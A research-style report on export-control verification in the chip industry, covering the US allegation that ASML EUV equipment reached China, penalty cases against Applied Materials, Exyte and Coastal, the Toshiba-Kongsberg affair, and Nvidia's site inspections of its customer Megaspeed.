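ASML replied the same day. According to Shah, Dey and Peverieri, it told Reuters that it had not sent China any EUV machines, or any parts or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". The document it had given officials in Washington was titled "No indication of any ASML EUV system in China". ASML has relied ever since on that document's count of 314 machines in operation and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China.

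On 23 June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington, mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, the bill to end sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines in China. The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) quotes him calling it "exceptional" for a minister to bring such concerns to Congress. The Economist reports that he also tried to convince Lutnick that the Netherlands strictly enforced its controls on EUV technology. On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates AI supply chains, so the two governments were still cooperating closely. Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* calls the signing an important win for American technology diplomacy.

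Sjoerdsma told The Economist on 2 July that his government was not currently investigating the allegation but would if there were something to investigate. He declined to describe his conversations about it.

A JA21 member of the Dutch parliament asked whether the government had known of the accusation before Bloomberg's report, whether the United States had shared any evidence, and whether there was reason to think the accusation might be well founded. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, gave a single answer to all three questions on 10 July. He wrote that the authorities act when enforcement gives them cause, and that this was not currently the case. He would not discuss in public what other countries had or had not shared, and he declined to assess ASML's denial. He did agree that unproven accusations should not steer Dutch export controls. An internal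 note recommending these answers, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), describes the Bloomberg article as sharing "rumours".

The Dutch government therefore neither supported the allegation nor cleared ASML of it. Judging by the minister's answers, Washington may have shared nothing, or shared something that Dutch officials found too weak to act on.

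After July the public argument was mostly about the MATCH Act. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media article that cites Reuters. In December Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, was still giving the same totals for EUV machines. By then the United States had apparently not published any evidence.

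### What each side offered as evidence

Against the allegation, ASML cited its count of machines, its remote monitoring and the difficulty of moving such a heavy machine. The count and the monitoring data come from ASML's own systems, so relying on them requires trusting the company. The argument from weight does not require that trust, and it makes the secret delivery of a complete, working machine very unlikely. Many industry experts also consider such a delivery very unlikely, according to The Economist.

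The Next Web also argues that ASML depends on its export licences, so secretly supplying one Chinese customer could destroy the company. This is a good reason to doubt that ASML's management approved a sale. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a sale by an employee, supplier or parts dealer, who would take the profit while ASML bore most of the risk.

Senior US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had indications ASML was not acting in good faith. According to Tom's Hardware, they said ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV machines, including specialised systems for transporting them. They would not show the evidence because it was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about whether it had proof that a machine was in China.

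Some people briefed on the allegation described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". This suggests that Lutnick had some information, perhaps a shipping document or an informant's report, that nobody had confirmed. Outsiders cannot judge how good that information was. Gore-Langton points out that the United States had aired suspicions about EUV machines in China before without producing evidence. That is a reason to give this allegation less weight until evidence appears.

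### What the allegation could have meant

ASML's two statements rule out different things. The count covers where complete machines are now, whoever moved them, while the denial covers what ASML itself shipped to China. The table compares both statements with the possible meanings of the allegation.

| What may have reached China | Does ASML's count contradict it? | Does ASML's denial contradict it? |
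|---|---|---|
| A complete EUV machine | Yes | Only if ASML shipped it |
| Parts or transport equipment from ASML | No | Yes for parts specially designed for EUV; unclear for the rest |
| EUV parts from suppliers or other third parties | No | No |
| DUV goods that officials took for EUV goods | No | No |
| Nothing from ASML, because officials had heard about the Chinese prototype | No | No |

If an inspector found a complete ASML EUV machine in a Chinese fab, the count would be wrong. The error would most likely be among the 26 decommissioned machines, because they send no data and are already out of service. They could also be shipped in pieces, which would not matter to a buyer who wanted a machine to study.

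According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC once bought an EUV machine that remains in the Netherlands. It is not publicly known whether ASML counts this machine as operating, as decommissioned or not at all, so an inspector should ask, though the answer may be simple.

**Parts or transport equipment from ASML.** The American officials spoke of "EUV-related" goods, while ASML denied shipping parts "specially designed" for EUV machines. Both statements could be true of a pump or cable that fits both EUV and DUV machines, since ASML could reasonably say that such a part was not specially designed for EUV. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that a licence is needed for equipment, components and technology that "explicitly fall under" its rules, so ASML might have shipped a shared part legally.

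The claim about transport equipment is harder to assess. Gore-Langton reports that ASML denies exporting EUV-related equipment, but the sentence ASML gave to the press covers equipment for use *in* an EUV machine, which may not include a lifting frame or shipping container used *with* one. If ASML did send such a frame to China, it could have been preparing to deliver an EUV machine or reusing a frame that also fits DUV machines. The frame's part number and the goods shipped with it would probably show which explanation is right.

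Some industry experts suspect that parts reached China through suppliers or other third parties, which neither of ASML's statements addresses. A supplier could have sold a mirror to a broker, or a chipmaker could have lost a spare, while all 340 machines stayed where ASML says they are. ASML says its own engineers handle components in customers' fabs. If so, a chipmaker is less likely to have lost a spare, but the risk that a supplier sold parts is unchanged.

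Other people think the dispute is about ASML's exports of DUV machines, parts and services, according to The Economist. Export controls do not cover most of these exports, which brought in about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. An official could have mistaken a DUV shipment for an EUV one, or Washington may have deliberately used the EUV allegation to press a complaint about lawful DUV sales. An accusation of bad faith would fit such a complaint, since a government that wanted stricter rules can be frustrated with a company that follows the existing ones.

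The Dutch member of parliament asked how the government separates factual questions about compliance from policy disagreements about China. Sjoerdsma pointed to his own earlier answer, which doesn't address the question.

An informant who reported an EUV machine in Shenzhen might have been describing the prototype that former ASML engineers reportedly built there. ASML's count of 340 machines would not include it, so the count could still be accurate. But Reuters had described the prototype in December 2025, months before the allegation became public, so American officials would surely have considered this explanation. The prototype may still have contributed to the suspicion, because the project reportedly uses parts from older ASML machines. Officials who traced such parts to the project could have concluded that ASML was the source.

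A complete machine is the least likely of these, because it is so large and so many people would have had to keep quiet about it. Parts from a third party, or goods that EUV and DUV machines share, are much more consistent with the little that officials have disclosed. ASML's count, its most prominent piece of evidence, is therefore strongest against the least likely version of the allegation.

### Why neither side could settle it in public

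ASML could have published the serial number and address of every EUV machine. Its customers would probably have objected, because the list would reveal how much advanced capacity each of them has. A sceptic would also have doubted the list because it came from ASML. Judging by the published documents, Bloomberg's description of the company as left to prove a negative, quoted by Gore-Langton, is fair.

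The United States had an easier task in principle, since one photograph of a machine in a Chinese fab, with a readable serial number, would have refuted the count. But a photograph can reveal who took it. If the evidence was an intercepted message or came from someone inside a Chinese company, publishing it could have ended the source's usefulness or put a person in danger. Protecting a source is a legitimate reason to withhold good evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether a government is doing that or has no evidence.

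The allegation was also vague, which made it harder to disprove. Even if ASML had been able to prove that all its machines were in place, officials could have replied that they were worried about parts. ASML told The Economist that it had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. Without a part number, a date or a place, its staff did not know which records to search.

The Dutch government was better placed than anyone to compare American intelligence with ASML's records. It has legal authority over ASML, and Sjoerdsma told parliament that it regularly exchanges information on export controls with the United States. It could have made the comparison in private and published only the conclusion, but it has not said that it did.

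### What each party stood to gain or lose

ASML had the most to lose from a confirmed diversion, which could have put its licences, reputation and sales in China at risk. Its shares fell after Bloomberg's report. China accounted for 19% of its net system sales in the first quarter of 2026, down from 36% in the previous quarter, according to The Star. Zhang reports that ASML expected a share of about 20% for the whole year. ASML therefore had reason to track its machines carefully, but also to keep quiet if any went missing.

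In November 2025, ASML had rejected any claim that it "would or did consciously and willingly break any agreement" with a government. That statement also does not rule out an accidental breach or one by a supplier.

The Dutch government wanted to protect both ASML, Europe's most valuable company, and its own right to decide on Dutch exports. A confirmed diversion would have embarrassed its licensing authorities just as it was telling Congress that existing controls were adequate. But the government has acted against ASML's commercial interests before. In late 2023, according to Gore-Langton, it partly revoked a licence for two DUV models bound for China. This makes its word more credible than that of a government that had always sided with the company.

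On the American side, the allegation supported the case for the MATCH Act. The Economist reports that some European officials and executives also suspect the Trump administration of trying to push ASML into moving more of its business to the United States. Lutnick's department has a financial interest in EUV technology too. According to NIST, the part of the department that runs the programme, the department signed a non-binding letter of intent in December 2025 to provide up to $150 million to xLight, an American company developing a new light source for EUV machines, in return for $150 million of equity. This is a weak motive for a false accusation, because xLight plans to demonstrate its light source on existing EUV machines, which only ASML makes, so harming ASML could also harm xLight.

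Sjoerdsma's government sees a contradiction in the American position. The United States wants to stop exports of older DUV machines to China but has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips there, even though making those chips requires some of the latest EUV machines. The criticism is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether EUV parts reached China.

The quarrel between Washington and The Hague also served China's interests, whether or not the allegation was true. If China had a machine or parts, it would want to hide them. It recently gave itself the power to penalise foreign companies that comply with American export controls, so ASML could face penalties there if it openly gave the United States a list of its Chinese deliveries.

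### Checks that could have settled it

Inspectors could have counted all 340 EUV machines. The 314 in operation belong to a small number of chipmakers, including TSMC and Samsung, in countries friendly to the United States, so inspectors would not have needed China's permission. American officials could have counted the ones in American fabs. Inspectors would have had to read the serial number on each machine and on its main modules, so that nobody could show them the same machine twice or an empty shell. A full count would have been better than a sample, because a sample could easily miss a single missing machine.

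Each of the 26 decommissioned machines would have taken more work to account for, because ASML would have needed to show who dismantled it, where, and what happened to its main modules. Reused modules should be in other machines, where an inspector could find them. If ASML scrapped the rest, it should have dated records from the company that destroyed them.

Inspectors could have checked the total of 340 against Zeiss's delivery records. If the number of machines and the serial numbers of their optics had matched the records, the claim that a complete machine was in China would have been very hard to believe.

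The allegation about parts would have needed a separate check. Dutch Customs could have listed everything ASML declared for export to China over several years, and engineers from outside the company could have compared the part numbers with the parts lists for EUV and DUV machines. Any parts used only in EUV machines would have contradicted ASML's denial. If the parts were used in both types, the question would have been whether exporting them needed a licence. The list should also have shown any transport frames. It would have missed misdeclared goods and goods sent through a third country, so investigators would also have needed records from ASML's suppliers and its foreign warehouses.

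The United States could have made that search far quicker by giving the Dutch authorities one detail in confidence, such as a part number, a shipping date or the name of a Chinese recipient. Officials can often pass on a detail like that without revealing how they got it. Dutch Customs could then have searched ASML's declarations for one shipment and opened a criminal investigation if the goods needed a licence that ASML didn't have.

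## Enforcement cases against equipment makers

Nobody has publicly shown that ASML lost track of an EUV machine. Its American rival Applied Materials knew where its machines were going but has admitted to 56 violations of export rules. It kept supplying the Chinese chipmaker SMIC after the US government had restricted sales to SMIC. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the facts in its February 2026 settlement order.

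### How Applied Materials kept supplying SMIC

SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion. Applied built the main modules of its ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China. These shipments did not require a licence at the time. In spring 2020, Applied's Global Trade Group, which advised the company on export rules, began planning for possible restrictions on SMIC. Under a new "dual-build" process, workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules and send them to Applied's South Korean subsidiary with the remaining parts. The subsidiary would finish and test the modules, then send them to SMIC.

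The last direct shipment left Gloucester on 21 September 2020. Four days later, BIS told Applied by letter that ion implanters for SMIC now needed a licence, because SMIC might divert them to military use. The next day a managing director told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to everything covered by American export rules.

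Applied sought licences but feared losing SMIC to foreign competitors while it waited. It estimated that $112–150 million a year in ion implanter revenue was at risk, and that the total cost of losing SMIC would be more than $1 billion a year. In January 2021, Applied's leaders promised SMIC's leaders that they would send the Korean shipments as soon as possible.

The first shipment left South Korea on 23 March 2021. By June 2022, Applied had sent modules for 54 ion implanters, worth $118,450,150. More than half went to SMIC's North China subsidiary in Beijing. SMIC had said the subsidiary could not expand without them. Two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, bring the total to 56 violations and $126,250,150. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, points out that BIS did not explain why the two attempts failed.

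### What the company believed

Applied's Global Trade Group believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the modules into foreign-made goods, so they no longer needed an American licence. Customs officials use this test to determine a product's country of origin for tariffs. Collmann Griffin, a former BIS official, told Kharon that the export regulations do not define "origin", so Applied had borrowed the test from customs law.

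BIS replied that the test is not in the export regulations. Production began in Massachusetts, and nearly all the parts, including foreign ones, came from there. Finishing the modules in South Korea did not change their origin. Because the modules were not foreign-made, they were not covered by the American rule that exempts many foreign-made products if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of their value.

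Applied's analysis relied heavily on how many hours of labour the modules needed in South Korea, which BIS considered irrelevant. One module of the high-current models needed no work in South Korea and was only stored there before going on to China.

Applied's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC. Staff then worked through a checklist based on the mistaken test, and if a shipment passed, they overrode the block by hand.

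BIS does not describe anyone at Applied objecting to the plan, though someone may have objected in documents that BIS did not publish. The Global Trade Group acknowledged that restricted American parts could not go to SMIC even from another country, but concluded that the dual-build process avoided this restriction.

Applied Materials says it misunderstood the regulations, and BIS also uses that word. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads the order differently, and its *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) refers to "evidence of active evasion". Both descriptions could be accurate. Applied created the Korean route to keep one restricted customer and continued to supply everyone else from Massachusetts, but its staff may have thought the route was legal. No court has tested what they believed, because the case was settled.

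### The investigation and the penalty

In October 2022 Applied Materials disclosed that federal prosecutors in Massachusetts had subpoenaed it for information about shipments to certain customers in China. In November 2023 Reuters reported that the criminal investigation concerned shipments to SMIC through South Korea (South China Morning Post's *US chip gear maker Applied Materials under criminal probe*). Applied received more subpoenas over the following months, including from the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Silicon UK's *US Extends Probe Into Applied Materials Over Alleged China Shipments*.

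It is not publicly known what first alerted the authorities. The BIS case number ends in "21", which may mean the bureau opened its file in 2021, while the shipments were still going on. BIS does not mention any voluntary disclosure by Applied.

Applied agreed to pay $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allowed. It was the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed (BIS (2026)) and equaled about 1% of Applied's revenue in its 2022 financial year. Most settlements are below the maximum, often far below it, because of mitigating factors, according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq. The employees and executives responsible no longer work for the company (BIS (2026)). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action.

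The Bureau of Industry and Security also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges, but suspended it on condition that Applied pays the fine on time and completes two audits. If activated, the denial would bar Applied from any dealings in goods covered by American export rules. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad during the violations, so an active denial would hurt it far more than the fine.

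Both audits, which cover 2026 and 2027, are internal, and Applied must send BIS the results by July of the following year. They apply to chipmaking equipment sent to or within China that is "subject to the Regulations". This could be a serious gap, because Applied's original mistake was to think that its Korean shipments were not subject to the regulations. An auditor who accepted that view in 2021 would have left out all of those shipments. BIS should ask for a list of everything Applied sent to China, including goods the company considers exempt.

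### Why accurate tracking did not prevent the violations

BIS published a schedule of the 54 shipments, with the date, value, model and SMIC subsidiary for each. Applied must already have had this information, since it took the orders and sent the modules. An inspector who compared Applied's register with the machines in SMIC's fabs could have found every machine at the right address.

Other kinds of tracking would not have raised an alarm either. A data link would have shown the machines at SMIC, where Applied meant them to be. A relocation lock would not have stopped them, because they went only to sites that Applied had approved. The violation was complete when the modules left South Korea without a licence.

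An outsider could still have found the problem in Applied's records. A list of overridden shipping blocks would have shown that staff repeatedly released shipments to a restricted company. Shipping records would have shown that Applied routed only SMIC's new ion implanters through South Korea. An auditor could have found that suspicious without knowing the correct legal test.

The easiest fix would be to add a column to the register for the licence that covers each machine. BIS knows which licences it has granted, so it could have compared them with Applied's deliveries to SMIC after December 2020 and found that the 54 ion implanters had none. This check would work even if Applied's lawyers had made an honest mistake, as long as the register included machines they considered exempt.

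This kind of error is more likely to affect ASML's claims about parts than its claim about its EUV machines. None of the EUV machines should be in China, whatever route they took, but ASML could perfectly track a part that fits both EUV and DUV machines and still be wrong about whether it needs a licence.

### Exyte and Coastal

Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs, broke American export rules through deliveries within China. In 2021 and 2022, its Chinese subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 items worth $2,850,030 to SMIC's Beijing company, mostly flowmeters and pressure sensors for a new fab. The subsidiary knew who would receive them but did not realise that a delivery within China could need an American licence, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*. Exyte reported the deliveries to BIS after discovering them and agreed to pay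 $1.5 million.

Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian company, makes brushes that clean wafers. Between May 2021 and May 2024 it sold brushes and related products worth $400,088 to two SMIC companies, usually through distributors but sometimes directly. It had no formal export compliance procedures at the time. After BIS contacted Coastal, a senior executive said the company had not known that these sales needed a licence (Kharon (2026)).

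BIS imposed a $1.7 million penalty on Coastal, more than four times the value of the sales. The law allows this because the maximum penalty for each violation is the higher of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which was $374,474 in the Applied case. BIS suspended Coastal's penalty for a year because the company had limited ability to pay. Coastal must also train its compliance staff, audit itself and report any further violations, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026).

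A lawyer named Fisher-Owens told Kharon that exporters used to be able to make Chinese distributors name their customers. This is now harder because Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore some American sanctions. A supplier in Coastal's position may in future be unable to find out where its products end up, even if it asks.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and false papers

The companies in the 2026 cases all said they had not understood the rules. In the 1980s, by contrast, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, lied to the Japanese government about what it was exporting.

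During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and most NATO countries coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. These controls barred sales to the Soviet Union of milling machines that could cut along more than two axes at once. Such machines can shape the curved blades of submarine propellers very precisely, which makes the propellers quieter.

Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines and delivered them in 1982 and 1983. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine's licence application described the machines as a simpler two-axis model, so the Japanese government had a complete set of documents for the wrong machine. Kongsberg also misled the Norwegian authorities about its computers. Toshiba Machine's engineers installed the machines at a shipyard in Leningrad, so the company knew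 where they were and what they could do.

Kazuo Kumagai, a former employee of the trading company that had helped arrange the sale, wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine but dropped the matter after the company denied the allegation. The United States kept pressing, and Japanese and Norwegian police investigated in 1987. A Tokyo court convicted two Toshiba Machine executives the following year, and the US Congress banned imports from the company for three years. Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, whose submarines had already begun to get quieter.

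The Japanese officials who questioned Toshiba Machine were relying on the suspect to check its own declaration. An engineer could have disproved the declaration by counting the axes on one of the machines in Leningrad, but the Soviet Union was very unlikely to allow that. Officials could have checked the machines before they left Japan.

### How self-disclosure reduces a penalty

A company that discovers it has broken US export rules can file a voluntary self-disclosure with BIS. For a serious violation, it notifies BIS first and then normally has 180 days to investigate and send a full account. It can report minor violations in a shorter form, several at a time. The company gets credit only if it files before the US government has learned of the same conduct from another source and started looking into it.

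BIS sets a starting figure for the penalty based on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious", meaning especially serious. The table shows how the guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024 would apply to a case the size of Applied's.

| Type of case | Starting figure with self-disclosure | Starting figure without self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value: $63 million | Up to the transaction value: $126 million |
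| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum: $126 million | Up to the legal maximum: $252.5 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure for other factors, such as cooperation, earlier violations and the quality of the company's compliance programme. Since the 2024 revision, choosing not to disclose a significant violation has counted against a company. BIS closes most self-disclosures with a warning letter or no action.

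Applied's penalty equals the highest figure in the table. Exyte paid about a quarter of its legal maximum, which Arnold & Porter (2026) puts at $5,700,060, but that was still slightly more than half the value of the items. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that Exyte had to pay even though it reported itself, the items were in the least restricted category and distributors had made the deliveries. That could discourage companies from reporting similar mistakes.

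Cooperation can also help a company avoid criminal charges. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). After cooperating with the government, Bosch became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

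### How the authorities found each case

| Case | When the conduct took place | How the authorities found out |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg | Early 1980s | A former trading company employee wrote to CoCom; American pressure later revived the case |
| Applied Materials | 2020–2022 | Not public; prosecutors had issued a subpoena by October 2022 |
| Exyte | 2021–2022 | Exyte told BIS |
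| Coastal | 2021–2024 | BIS contacted the company; the reason is not public |

As far as is publicly known, none of these investigations began with a press report. Reuters identified SMIC as the customer in the Applied case more than a year after the first known subpoena. Intelligence may have contributed to the Applied and Coastal cases, but governments rarely reveal such sources.

Customs declarations apparently exposed none of the four cases either, and would have been of limited use. American officials would have seen Applied send modules to its own subsidiary in South Korea, which was legal. South Korean officials would have seen the modules leave for China, but had no duty to enforce American licensing rules. Exyte's suppliers delivered within China, so the deliveries that broke the rules produced no export declarations. Coastal often sold through distributors, so the paperwork may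 have named them instead of SMIC. Toshiba Machine gave a false description of what it shipped.

Trade records work better when the goods cross a border into a forbidden country under the maker's name, as Tsugami's lathes did when they entered Russia. Physical inspections can also find goods that did not show up in the paperwork, such as the Mitutoyo device in Libya.

### Why known cases cannot give the rate of violations

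Estimating how common violations are from the number of confirmed cases requires an independent estimate of how many violations the authorities miss. Ten confirmed violations in a year would mean 20 in total if the authorities catch half of them, but 1,000 if they catch one in a hundred.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Companies with compliance departments are more likely to notice their mistakes and report them. Large companies keep emails, shipping records and licence applications that investigators can subpoena. A broker who sells a few machines for cash and then dissolves the company leaves far fewer records. Known cases of AI chip smuggling have the same bias.

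Investigators' priorities also affect the sample. Almost every BIS case over chip exports to China in early 2026 involved SMIC, according to Kharon. SMIC may well receive more illegal shipments than other Chinese chipmakers, but investigators also have more reason to examine sales to a well-known company on the Entity List. A little-known fab could receive diverted machines for years without attracting attention.

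Cases take years to become public. Applied's first illegal shipment left South Korea in March 2021, and the settlement came almost five years later. The surge of penalties in early 2026 therefore reflects what companies did between 2020 and 2024. If companies changed their behaviour in response, the effect might not appear in enforcement figures until around 2030.

For the same reasons, the lack of a public enforcement case over ASML's EUV machines is only weak evidence that none has been diverted. To estimate how often diversion happens, inspectors would have to check machines chosen at random, including ones nobody suspects.

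## A supplier's own inspections: Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, has already tried the kind of inspection the House committee wants toolmakers to do in fabs. It sent its own staff to check a customer's equipment and then announced that it was where it should be. The customer was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American prosecutors are now investigating over chips that may have gone to China. AI chips differ from lithography machines in important ways, but this case is unusually well documented. Import records and sworn testimony let readers compare what Nvidia's staff saw with what the company said.

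### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed buys AI chips and rents out their computing power. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A congressional aide later told Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, that Megaspeed had no reported revenue at the time and that its ownership had just passed to an apparent shell company. Teter replied that Nvidia's review "did not find any red flags", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

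By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 chips. Bloomberg took these figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, and *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* summarises its findings. More than half of the chips belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow China to buy.

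Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors, server makers and other partners, and individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products soon after it was set up. Most of those chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for supplying the Chinese military, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of a New York Times investigation. Nvidia therefore needed other companies' sales records to know what Megaspeed owned.

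Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. The Trump administration later scrapped that system. The unopened boxes may have an innocent explanation, since a company rushing to beat a deadline could easily buy more chips than it had room to install.

### The inspections and the stop on sales

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia knew that the department was checking hardware shipped to Megaspeed in late 2024 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview*, 2026). American authorities also requested records on Megaspeed around that time, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia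 Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025. They suspected Megaspeed and several other companies of making false declarations when buying servers, which had gone through Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps further, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

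In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive. The joint statement says Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June.

Nvidia has given conflicting dates for that decision. A company spokesman also dated it to June, but Teter told congressional investigators that he ordered the block in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter said he acted after Megaspeed refused Nvidia access to its Malaysian facilities for compliance checks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's team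 inspect some boxed equipment awaiting installation, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Both men may be describing the same refusal. Teter also said that Nvidia did not tell the US government it had listed Megaspeed.

Megaspeed continued to import Nvidia chips after the ban. In November 2025 it brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, into Malaysia, according to trade records cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's spokesman said the Commerce Department had allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban, but $787 million of new chips seems unlikely to fit that description.

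Teter's testimony suggests a simpler explanation. Nvidia does not automatically tell server makers when it adds a company to the no-sell list, so one of them could have filled Megaspeed's order without knowing about the ban. Teter also confirmed that Nvidia can see who the server makers' customers are, so it could have warned the server makers. Neither the supplier of the November shipment nor the date of Megaspeed's order is publicly known.

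### What Nvidia said its visits had confirmed

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips its partners shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". Sales to Megaspeed had already stopped by then, in either June or October. If Teter and Huang described the reason for the stop correctly, Nvidia was vouching for all of the equipment after Megaspeed had refused to let it see some. The statement could still be true if Megaspeed later opened the boxes.

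Bloomberg's figures make the statement harder to accept. According to inventory details that Nvidia shared with American officials, its teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips in Megaspeed's data centres. The customs records imply that Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000, at least 50,000 of them before the November shipment. Even if "a few thousand" meant 5,000, Nvidia's staff had seen no more than a tenth of the chips delivered before that shipment.

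Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and found that the hardware had not gone to China. It declined to say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centres. In mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. If that meant 98% of 136,000 chips, about 2,700 would still be unaccounted for.

Both the list and the count had problems. Nvidia had given American officials a total for the chips that its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed, and Bloomberg found that it was 50,000 too low. An inspector working from such a list could find every chip on it and miss 50,000 others. An inspector would face the same completeness problem with ASML's register, but in Megaspeed's case journalists had customs records to compare with the supplier's figures.

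Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators. According to Stanciuc, two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy. An operator might know its tenant under another name, or the equipment might have moved since the visit. A dated visit report listing the tenant's name and the chips' serial numbers would have shown which explanation was correct.

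### What is established, alleged and denied

No court has found that Megaspeed sent chips to China. By 11 November 2026 there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation. In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, although they judged that she had knowingly played down her role in the company.

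Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls and has cooperated with the authorities. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Since Megaspeed is paying for the census, its value will depend on whether outsiders can check the serial numbers against the server makers' delivery records.

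The most serious allegation, reported by Bloomberg in November 2026, is that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. If the report is right, banned chips reached China, but they may not have belonged to Megaspeed, because the two firms could have bought them elsewhere. Here too, investigators could settle whether the chips had been Megaspeed's if they obtained the serial numbers.

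Nvidia has retreated from its earlier assurances. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren sent the company (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In December 2026 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Huang's position on Megaspeed also changed within two days. On 1 December 2026 he told House investigators in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". His statement for the Senate hearing on 3 December said only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips there (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). Proof of diversion would contradict the first statement but not necessarily the second. When asked whether he knew of any diversion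 by Megaspeed, Teter said he did not think he knew "even today".

What Nvidia knew matters legally because American export rules use a "knowledge" standard. BIS guidance, which Warren quotes, warns that regulators may treat a company as having known about a violation if it goes ahead with a sale despite red flags it cannot explain. A customer's refusal to open boxes is an obvious red flag, and stopping sales was a sensible response. Publicly vouching for the customer a few weeks or months later is much harder to defend.

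### How much a site visit can support

A supplier that says it visited a site and found the chips may have done anything from walking past crates to carrying out a full audit. The table separates four things an inspector might do.

| What the inspector does | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sees racks and boxes | Equipment of roughly the right kind was there that day | Boxes may be empty, and racks may hold something else |
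| Counts the chips | At least that many were there | The customer may move the same chips from site to site between visits |
| Matches serial numbers with sales records | Those particular chips were there | Labels can be false, and the sales records may be incomplete |
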